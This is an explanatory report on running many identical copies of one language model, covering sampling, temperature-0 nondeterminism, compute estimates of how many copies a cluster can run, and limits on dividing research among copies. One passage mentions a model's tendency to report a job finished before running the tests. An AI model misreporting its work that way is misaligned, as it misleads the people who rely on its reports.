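# Running many identical copies of one AI model: parallel work, shared errors and the alternative of specialist training

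## What a copy of a model is

Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run that model on as many computers as it can get. Each running instance is a copy. Copies can work at the same time, on separate tasks or on the same one, so a single training run can produce thousands or millions of copies with the same abilities. When a million people type questions to a chatbot at once, a million copies of one model (or of a few) answer them, and no copy has access to the other conversations. Companies also use groups of copies for a single job, such as writing a large piece of software. A hundred copies usually get less than a hundred times as much done as one. The size of the shortfall depends on the job, and much of it comes from what the copies have in common.

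### Weights, context and sampling

The models in this report are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights hold everything the model has learned, from French grammar to the conventions of a programming language, and ordinary use does not change them. The model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A copy's context is all the text it has to work from at a given moment: its instructions, any documents, results from tools such as a search engine, and its own earlier output.

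To write, a copy repeats one calculation. From the weights and the context it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds that token to the context and starts again. The random draw is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how random it is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

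pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a copy has written "The fault is in the", and only two continuations have any real chance, "parser" with a score of 2 and "cache" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the copy writes "parser" 73% of the time. At temperature 2 the figure drops to 62%, and at 0.5 it rises to 88%. As T approaches 0 the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and by convention temperature 0 means that the copy always picks the token with the highest score.

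Two copies loaded with the same weights and given the same context compute the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences that turn out to matter. Each copy then draws its next word separately. In the example, at temperature 1, they would write different words 39% of the time. Since each word becomes part of the context for the next, an early difference can lead to very different answers. Both answers still come from the same distribution, so asking one copy twice, with a fresh context each time, gives the same spread of answers as asking two copies once each, but using two copies saves time.

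(The word "copy" is a little loose as regards hardware. A server usually loads the weights once and runs many contexts through them together. Each of those contexts counts as a copy here, because each one proceeds as if it had the model to itself.)

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

At temperature 0, a model doesn't choose tokens at random, so two copies with the same context should produce identical text. In practice they often don't. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect and traced its cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical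 for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. A language model computes its scores from a vast number of such sums, so the order of addition can change the scores too.

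People usually attributed this variation to graphics processors, which run many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times, gives exactly the same bits each time, and the calculation by which a language model produces a token normally contains no step that depends on which part of the processor finishes first. The variation comes from the number of requests the server is handling. The server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums to suit the size of the batch. It may split a long sum into pieces and add them together afterwards when the batch is small, to keep the whole processor busy, but it doesn't need to when the batch is large. The order of addition therefore changes with the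 load, which changes the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher. The variation looks random to users because they don't control how many other people send requests at the same moment.

The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, this change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42, although the researchers attributed much of the slowdown to software that was not yet optimised. An operator who wants to replay exactly what a copy did, say to investigate a failure, might well accept the slower speed.

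This variation probably adds little diversity of ideas. Rounding can change only choices that were already nearly even, and the outputs in the Feynman test first diverged between two correct descriptions of the same place.

### What can differ between copies, and what cannot

Copies can differ in their input, their random draws, the tools available to them, and what they have accumulated during a task, such as earlier conversation, test results, and notes saved to a file. Apart from the random draws, all of these affect a copy through its context.

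All the copies have the same weights, so they share the knowledge and tendencies the model acquired in training. If the model learned outdated information about a payment library, all hundred copies have it, and a copy can avoid the resulting errors only if its context contains a correction, such as the library's current documentation. Similarly, if the model tends to report a job as finished before running the tests, an instruction may suppress the habit in one copy, but the tendency remains in the weights and a copy without the instruction will show it. Apart from random draws, the copies behave differently only because their contexts differ, so if two copies exchanged contexts, they would exchange behaviour too.

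A copy of a model is exact only if it has the same weights as the original. Operators sometimes round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which produces a very similar model but not an identical one.

### Copying compared with hiring

Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. A firm that wants a second engineer exactly like its best one cannot copy her, so it has to look for somebody else, whose education took decades and went differently. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that a person needs nine months of gestation and then two or even three decades before doing productive work, and that raising a child to 18 in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000.

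Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, argues that exactly the same digital model can run on many machines because its knowledge isn't tied to particular hardware. When a system learns by exploiting the quirks of one piece of analogue equipment, its knowledge is lost when that equipment fails. The only way to pass the knowledge on is to train a successor to mimic the original's outputs, which is slow and difficult. Hinton adds that thousands of identical digital agents could each study a different dataset and pool what they learn by averaging. That pooling is training, however, and it produces new weights from which a new generation of identical copies can start.

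A new copy therefore starts with everything the model learned in training, but like a new employee, it doesn't know things specific to the team, such as why the team abandoned its old database last spring. The employee learns this over several weeks of conversations and meetings, while the copy has to find it in its context. Somebody needs to write it down only once, because every copy can use the same text.

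The idea of copied workers is older than language models. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, observed that copies of a software model of a human brain would need no upbringing or job training, and would start out identical but diverge with experience. He also suspected that a large family of copies would lack the diversity of thought that creative trades reward. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies willing to be deleted for a shared purpose would outcompete individuals who put themselves first. He applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, included duplicability in a list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage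 for digital agents over biological agents*, and called a group of identical or nearly identical programs a "copy clan". Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described an economy of emulated people, or "ems", in which an employer trains one for a job and copies it a million times. Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applied the idea to companies staffed entirely by AI systems. Such a company could copy entire teams that work well together, and because it spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies, it could afford to give each one expertise in every relevant field. Patel was 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. All of these works are about machines that did not exist at the time of writing, so they give reasons to expect a gain from copying but do not measure one.

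Present language models also differ from the minds that Hanson and Shulman were considering. Experience permanently changes a brain, and presumably an emulated one too, so its copies would drift apart. Shulman proposed to prevent this by deleting each copy after a short spell of work and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state. A language model in ordinary use doesn't need this, because its weights don't change and whatever a copy learns on the job is lost with its context. The drawback is that this learning can't build up over time. Hanson notes the same drawback for what he calls spurs, copies that exist for one working day or less and are two or three times cheaper. Saving notes for later copies recovers some of the learning. So does another of Shulman's suggestions, which is to take a new snapshot once a worker has absorbed the information for a job and make the copies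 from that. With a language model, an engineer can have one copy read through a large program, save the resulting context, and start twenty copies from it.

### Three uses of copies

Suppose a software team consists of 100 copies of one model. Its manager can split a job among them, have them all attempt the same problem, or have them vote on a question.

To split a job, the manager gives each copy a different module of the program. One copy writes the login page, another the search function and another the billing. Every copy's output goes into the product. Often a further copy, the lead agent, divides the work and combines the results. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes this kind of collective as especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Steps that must be done in sequence and the work of fitting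 the parts together limit the gain.

Repeated attempts work well on a stubborn bug. All 100 copies get the same report and code, but their random draws lead them to different repairs, and an automatic test suite checks each one. The manager keeps one repair that passes, so a single success among 100 attempts is enough. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on the economic effects of copyable minds, a digital person similarly makes hundreds of copies of herself to try different approaches to a problem and keeps only the most successful. Repeated attempts at a bug help only as far as the tests can tell a good repair from a bad one, and they don't help if no attempt has a real chance of solving it.

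No test can immediately settle a design question, such as whether to keep customer records in one database or several. The manager can still ask all 100 copies separately and adopt the most common answer, but if only one copy is correct, the other 99 will outvote it. Voting removes mistakes that a few copies make through random sampling, but adding more copies doesn't remove an error that the weights make likely in every copy.

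Real projects mix these uses, and the right fix depends on which limit caused the problem. A manager might divide the program into 20 modules and assign five copies to attempt each one. If the modules pass their own tests but fail to work together, a sixth attempt at each module will not help, because the problem is how the job was divided.

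## How many copies a given amount of computing can run

A team of 100 copies would use only a small fraction of the hardware that trained the model. Training takes so much more computing than use does that a company that has just finished a large training run can run hundreds of thousands of copies on the same machines. The essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* derives this number with a short calculation.

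### The count from the training cluster

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. To produce one token, the model uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, with about 2 used to predict the token and about 4 to work backwards through the calculation and find how each weight should change.

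Suppose a model has p parameters and trains on m tokens for each of them, so mp tokens in all. Training takes 6 × p × mp = 6mp² operations. If it lasts N seconds, the cluster performs 6mp²/N operations a second. When the same cluster runs the model, at 2p operations per token, it generates

(6mp²/N) / 2p = 3mp/N tokens per second.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 20 training tokens per parameter and a training run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 7 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads, the cluster can run about 140,000 copies.

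Since mp is the number of tokens in the training text, the formula means the cluster can generate tokens three times as fast as it processed them during training. In this case it processed 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 2.3 million a second.

The larger a model is, the more copies of it can run on the cluster that trained it. At a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, the computing needed to train a model grows with the square of its size, while the computing needed to run a copy grows only in proportion to its size. A model ten times as large therefore needs a cluster 100 times as powerful to finish training in the same 100 days, and that cluster can run ten times as many copies. For a model with 100 trillion parameters and a year of training, the essay calculates 200 million tokens a second.

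The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 estimate of how to train the most capable model with a fixed amount of computing. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, which is slightly less capable but takes less computing to run. At 80 tokens per parameter, the same amount of training computing produces a model with 500 billion parameters instead of a trillion, and the cluster generates 14 million tokens a second instead of 7 million.

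The essay also estimates how many copies the world's AI chips could run. When GPT-4 was current, the author put the chips' combined speed at about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a quarter of them trained one model for a year at half their rated speed, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then generate 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies. The author concedes that a quarter is probably too high, because many of those chips lack the memory to run such a large model.

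The author concludes from these numbers that AI should overtake the world's AI researchers while each token from a model is still worth much less to AI research than one second of a human researcher's thinking. If the two were worth the same, the copies together would already far outproduce the researchers. AI would overtake them earlier by using long chains of reasoning, dividing work into small pieces and making many attempts. The author acknowledges that this argument assumes quantity can make up for quality.

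### Sharing one machine

The formula uses the same hardware efficiency for running a model as for training it, so it overestimates the number of copies. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens at once. A copy that is writing has to finish each token before it can begin the next, although it can read a long document in parallel, much as in training. For each token the copy writes, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic for one token.

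Servers get round this by batching: they fetch each weight once and use it on every copy's context before moving to the next. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token for the simplest case, a model on one chip with short contexts:

time per token = the larger of wp/B and 2pb/C

Here w is the number of bytes per weight, B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second, b is the number of contexts in the batch, and C is the number of operations the chip performs each second. The first term is the time for reading the weights, and the second is the time for arithmetic. Only the second depends on the number of copies.

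Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at that precision and reads about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes. With those figures the formula gives, in round numbers:

| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
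| 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
| 600 | 100 | 60,000 |

A single copy leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time, because the chip spends most of that time reading the model's weights from memory. About 300 copies can share each reading of the weights without slowing each other down. At that point the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, and each extra copy slows the rest. This break-even number is b = wC/2B, where w is the number of bytes per weight, C is the chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, and B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. It depends on the chip and the precision of the weights but not on the size of the model.

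The table leaves out the memory that contexts use. The server stores intermediate results for every token in a copy's context so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and each copy needs its own store, called a cache. In Llama 3 8B the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights fill 16, which leaves 64 for the cache, enough for about 490,000 tokens. With 300 copies, each gets only 1,600 tokens, a few pages of text. If every copy has a context of 100,000 tokens, as an agent working on a large program might, the chip has room for only four copies.

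Batching doesn't reduce this work, since the chip has to read each copy's cache separately for every token that copy writes. The four copies with long contexts would write about 50 tokens a second each, or 200 in total, compared with 60,000 for a full batch with very short contexts. This is a harsh case, with one chip and no compression. Copies that start from the same saved context can share that part of the cache. Some models are also designed to have smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores a compressed version, but the step that uses it takes about four times as much arithmetic. Even so, the number of copies a machine can run depends heavily on how much each one has to keep in its context.

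An operator can also spread one model over several chips. Each chip then reads only part of the weights, so every copy runs faster. But the chips have to exchange partial results several times in each of the model's layers, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Erdil uses a simplified calculation of this delay to find when adding another chip would slow the copies down. The estimated top speed is 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, on 11 H100s, and 234 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B, on 26. For GPT-4, it is 56 tokens a second on 173 chips, if an unofficial account of its design is right. Real services run slower than this. As a rule of thumb, the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the model's size.

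Adding chips can speed up a single copy only up to a point, after which extra chips can only run more copies. Even before that point, running each copy faster means running fewer of them. Traffic between chips grows with the size of the batch, so an operator who wants fast answers has to use smaller batches.

For these reasons, chips usually do fewer calculations per second when serving a model than when training one. If a cluster reached 40% of its rated speed in training but only 10% in serving, the 140,000 copies in the first example would fall to 35,000. Techniques such as storing the weights with fewer digits or training a smaller model to imitate the large one can raise the number of copies.

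### Models that use only some of their weights

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights are in separate blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used to produce a given token, called active parameters, can be a small fraction of the total. Training and running the model both require operations only for the active parameters, so the fraction cancels out of the earlier formula, and a cluster can still generate tokens three times as fast as it processed them in training.

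The cluster itself can be much smaller, though. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on the same 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. By the formula, training it takes a twentieth of the computing that the ordinary trillion-parameter model needed, and the smaller cluster can still generate 7 million tokens a second. So a given cluster can run about 20 times as many copies of this model as of an ordinary model with the same total size.

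Memory limits that saving. The machine has to store all trillion weights, since any token may need any expert. When the batch is large, it also has to read nearly all of them, because different copies use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 16, chosen independently, a batch of b copies uses on average a fraction 1 − (15/16)ᵇ of the experts. That is 6% for one copy, 64% for 16 copies and 98% for 64.

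With large batches, the chips read the whole model but do arithmetic for only a small part of it for each copy, so it takes more copies to keep the arithmetic units busy. When a twentieth of the weights are active, the break-even batch is about 20 times larger, at about 6,000 copies instead of the 300 an ordinary model needs. A company with millions of users can easily fill such batches, but a firm running ten copies on its own hardware gets much less of the benefit.

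### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

The number of copies does not measure how much work they do. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, tried to estimate how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on the tasks that its model GPT-5 was able to do. Its estimate was about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, with about 44% of them, or 480,000, running models for users and the rest doing training and experiments. It assumed that chips serving a model reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5's size is not public, so Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. This gave an estimate of 10 to 100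 trillion tokens a day.

A second estimate, based on usage, served as a check. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day at the time. At 4,000 tokens per message, that would be 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding 25% for outside software that calls the model directly would bring GPT-5's output to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder, and Epoch AI did it in two ways. The first assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth one token of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 80 million people. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an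 eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens equal the daily work of 2.4 to 24 million people. The published median of 7 million people combines both conversions.

Producing 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 4.4 million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Each copy would do the work of 18 people by the thinking-speed conversion, or of between half a person and five people by the METR conversion. So the uncertainty about how much human work a token represents matters at least as much as the uncertainty about OpenAI's chips. That amount also varies by task. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would come to.

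Epoch AI compares its result with an older method, which divides the available computing by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day, so 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough for about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and calls it about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures don't support that ratio. Its estimate of 7 million is 60 times 116,000, or 70 times the rounded number. The two methods still give very different results, and nobody knows how many operations a second a brain performs.

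The estimate covers only work that GPT-5 could do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. A debugging job that GPT-5 can do might cost $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 in wages for an engineer who takes an hour. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but at most about a hundredth of the world's workforce. If most of the copies worked on AI research, the relevant comparison would be the staff of the leading AI companies, around 10,000 people altogether by Epoch AI's rough count.

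### Numbers reported in 2026

The hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Another year at that rate, with nothing else changed, would raise the number of digital workers from 7 million to 28 million by October 2026. This is only an extrapolation, since newer models may use more tokens per task and can do tasks that GPT-5 could not.

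Google's chief executive reported in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Outside developers' software accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the total. Google's own programmers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day with its AI coding tools, up from half a trillion in March.

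Google's totals count the tokens its models read as well as those they write, so dividing a total by a writing speed of 50 tokens a second overstates the number of copies running. A coding agent may read a whole file to change one line, and it reads far faster than it writes. If all 3 trillion tokens that Google's coding tools process each day were written, they would keep about 700,000 copies busy around the clock. If only one in 20 were written, they would keep about 35,000 busy. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* made a similar objection to an earlier total, arguing that it mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use the products or what they get from them.

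In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a test suite. The count comes from figures Anthropic published in September on its internal use of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these figures as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own successors. The count covers only one of the company's platforms, and the 30,000 agents may not all have had the same weights, because Anthropic has several models.

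Thirty thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, would use about a fifth of the cluster in the trillion-parameter example, and actual use would be lower because agents don't write all the time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than 1 billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from this platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. While an agent waits for a test or search to finish, the chips do no arithmetic for it, but its cache still takes up memory unless the server moves it elsewhere.

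One company can now run tens of thousands of copies at once. The number is still limited by competing uses for the chips, since a chip running an internal agent can't also serve a customer or train the next model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

### Why doubling the computing can more than double the output

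Training is a cost that all the copies share. A company that doubles its computing can run twice as many copies, and it can also train a better model for every one of them to run. Erdil and Besiroglu, in an essay for Epoch AI, call this property "train once, deploy many" and use it to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale: twice the input gives more than twice the output. (A company that trains several specialists has to pay for each one's training separately.)

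Write T for the computing a company spends on training a model, I for the computing it spends on running the model, and f(T, I) for the output. Erdil and Besiroglu make two assumptions:

- With the model fixed, output is proportional to the computing that runs it, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. Twice the copies do twice the work.
- Training and running can substitute for each other. If a company divides T by any factor x, it can keep the same output by multiplying I by xᶜ, where c is a constant.

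The second assumption reflects ordinary engineering choices. A less thoroughly trained model can often match a better one by using more computing at run time, either to reason at greater length or to make several attempts and keep the best. A company can also spend more on training so that a small model can do the work of a larger one. Earlier work at Epoch AI suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. At c = 1, a model with a tenth of the training needs ten times the computing at run time to do the same work.

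Setting x equal to T in the second assumption trades away all of the training and gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × Tᶜ. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × Tᶜ. Doubling both T and I therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2ᶜ, which is more than 2 for any positive c. If c = 1, output quadruples because there are twice as many copies and each turns its computing into output twice as efficiently. If c = 0.5, output grows by a factor of about 2.8.

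If AI systems could make computer chips without human help, the same relation would make growth accelerate. More chips would train better models and run more copies, which would then produce chips even more quickly. Each doubling of accumulated training would multiply the growth rate by 2ᶜ. Erdil and Besiroglu present this as a toy economy in which chips never wear out and all output goes into making more of them.

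In practice, the trade-off between training and running a model covers only a few factors of ten, beyond which no amount of extra running makes up for too little training. This limit alone doesn't refute the argument for increasing returns, which requires the trade-off to hold only within some range of ratios of training to running. A company that doubles both keeps the ratio the same. But every task also requires some minimum amount of computing. Even the best-trained model needs at least about one operation to produce an original token, and more training will stop improving performance on the task well before that point. Returns therefore increase for some number of doublings and then level off. The calculation also assumes stable prices, but a large increase in AI output would probably lower the price of whatever the copies make.

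The weakest assumption is that twice as many copies do twice as much work. Suppose instead that doubling the copies multiplies output by 2ᵃ, with a less than 1. Output is then proportional to (I × Tᶜ)ᵃ, and doubling both I and T multiplies it by 2 to the power a(1 + c). At c = 1, output still more than doubles if a is above one half, meaning that doubling the copies alone raises output by more than 41%. Copies that answer unrelated questions for different customers should easily exceed that, but copies that work on a single project may not, because they depend on each other's results.

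## Splitting one job among many copies

Copies that share a project often have to wait for each other. Suppose a program would take one copy 100 hours to write. The first 5 hours go to the overall design and the last 5 to testing the finished program, and neither step can overlap with the rest. The other 90 hours are spent writing modules that don't depend on each other. A hundred copies can write the modules in 0.9 hours, which cuts the whole job to 10.9 hours and makes it 9.2 times as fast. A million copies would write the modules almost instantly, but design and testing would still take 10 hours, so adding copies can never make the job more than 10 times as fast.

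The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967, and programmers call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the job has to run in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

and the speed-up can never exceed 1/s. The table gives the speed-up for three values of s.

| Copies | 1% in sequence | 10% in sequence | 50% in sequence |
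|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The law limits how soon the copies can finish but doesn't make the job much more expensive, because a waiting copy costs little and a hundred copies together write roughly as many tokens as one copy would alone.

The limit also loosens when the job grows. If the program had ten times as many modules and still needed only 10 hours of design and testing, there would be 910 hours of work, and 100 copies would finish it in 19 hours, or 48 times as fast as one. (Testing usually takes longer for a larger program, so the real gain would be smaller.)

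### Briefing the copies and merging their work

So far the calculation treats dividing the job as free. In practice the lead agent has to tell each copy what to do, then read what comes back and fit it together. Suppose this takes three minutes per copy and the lead agent deals with the copies one after another. With n copies the job now takes

10 + 90/n + n/20 hours.

The time falls to 14.2 hours with about 42 copies, then rises. With 100 copies the job takes 15.9 hours. With 500 it takes about 35, because the lead agent spends 25 hours briefing and merging.

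The lead agent can hand some of this to deputies. If ten deputies each supervise ten copies, the lead agent spends half an hour on the deputies and each deputy spends half an hour on its own group, so the job takes 11.9 hours. But every result then reaches the lead agent as a summary of a summary, and a detail that matters elsewhere in the program may be lost. Letting the copies talk to each other directly avoids the summaries but can create a lot of messages. Ten copies form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and every message a copy reads takes up room in its context.

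### More researchers, smaller returns

Research is harder to divide than a program whose parts are already known, because two teams can spend a year discovering the same thing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A company that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, and the second batch is worth as much as the first, whereas a second blueprint for the same invention is worth almost nothing.

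Economists usually allow for this by assuming that the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ is a constant below 1. (λ plays the same role here as the exponent a did earlier for copies in general.) With a hundred times as many researchers, progress is ten times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

These models also assume that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Write A for the level of technology and β for how quickly the difficulty rises:

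growth rate of A = k × N^λ / A^β

where k is a constant. For A to grow at a steady rate, N^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of N. So if a technology has improved steadily, and faster than the number of people working on it has grown, λ must be larger than β.

Better AI software lets the same chips run more copies. Suppose copies do all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. Then the number of copies, N, is proportional to the efficiency of the software, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. One historical comparison is enough to determine whether λ is larger than β, without estimating λ separately.

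Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the pace of software improvement with the growth of research effort in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One estimate has the computing needed to train a language model of given ability halving about every eight months, and another has the cost of running one halving in a little under four. Forethought chooses a figure between the two, six months, as the doubling time for software efficiency. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so copies working on AI could set off accelerating progress on fixed hardware. However, a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and each new model may take months to train. Forethought expects both limits to slow progress, but notes that better algorithms have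 also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs.

In a separate Forethought project, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies what they would expect if 30 digital copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have the employee's skills and think 30 times as fast as a person, so the company would have 900 times as much thinking done. It would have enough extra hardware to run the copies, but the computing available for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

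The researchers guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times as fast, though one expected a smaller speed-up in the near term, with the next three years' progress taking two. If the speed-up is 900^λ, guesses of 2 to 20 correspond to a λ between about 0.1 and 0.44. This range roughly indicates how much of the added research effort they thought would be wasted. It isn't an estimate of the usual λ, because the scenario combines more researchers with faster ones and limits the computing they need.

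Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so extra thinking would not help very much. Others expected the copies to get more out of each experiment by avoiding subtle bugs, stopping failed runs early, or testing ideas on small models first. They disagreed widely about the size of these gains, and their estimates of how much having no bugs would speed up experimental work ranged from 5% to fivefold. Small tests take little more than the time needed to write the code, but they can mislead. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

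One interviewee doubted that the work would divide well, because the copies might spend their time reviewing each other's code, as engineers do at an overstaffed company. Another thought that sharing the same weights might make copies easier to coordinate than employees. There were only five interviewees, all found through the interviewers' own contacts, so their disagreement is better evidence of how much informed opinion varies than of how well copies would divide the work. The interviews also date from March 2024, before AI agents could do much programming by themselves.

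### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, objects that if progress is proportional to N^λ, as in the standard model, enough researchers can make it arbitrarily fast, whatever positive value λ takes. At λ = 0.5, for example, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory trying to raise its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team with today's tools, productivity will not have doubled ten minutes later. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, build it and test it, probably several times, before the factory produces more.

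Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing and coordinating research and combining the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of N, the number of researchers available, and P, the number that current tools can keep usefully occupied. Suppose P is 10,000 and a company goes from 10,000 automated researchers to a million. The standard model with λ = 0.5 predicts progress ten times as fast. In Trammell's model, the extra 990,000 add nothing until P rises. A simulator accurate enough to test many changes to the factory at once would raise P, as would better software for running teams of agents.

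What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast P grows.

- If P grows at least as fast as the number of researchers, it never gets in the way and the standard result holds.
- If P grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, and it doesn't keep rising.

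In this model, Forethought's comparison could still rule out accelerating progress on fixed hardware if AI software had improved more slowly than its research inputs grew. If the software improved faster, the outcome still depends on P. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the difficulty of using them together, so we can't tell from the historical record where the ceiling is.

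Trammell argues that even in AI research, no company could have enough chips to try every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store. Researchers have to choose experiments in light of earlier ones. Each experiment also contains calculations that must wait for earlier calculations, as in Amdahl's law. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but a single experiment won't finish sooner unless the chips themselves run faster.

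Copies have some advantages as colleagues, because they start with the same weights and context and can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell accepts that replacing people with copies could therefore produce a large jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but he expects this jump to happen only once. After that, further increases have to come from research into coordination, which faces the same limits as any other research.

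I find nothing in the argument that puts a number on the ceiling.

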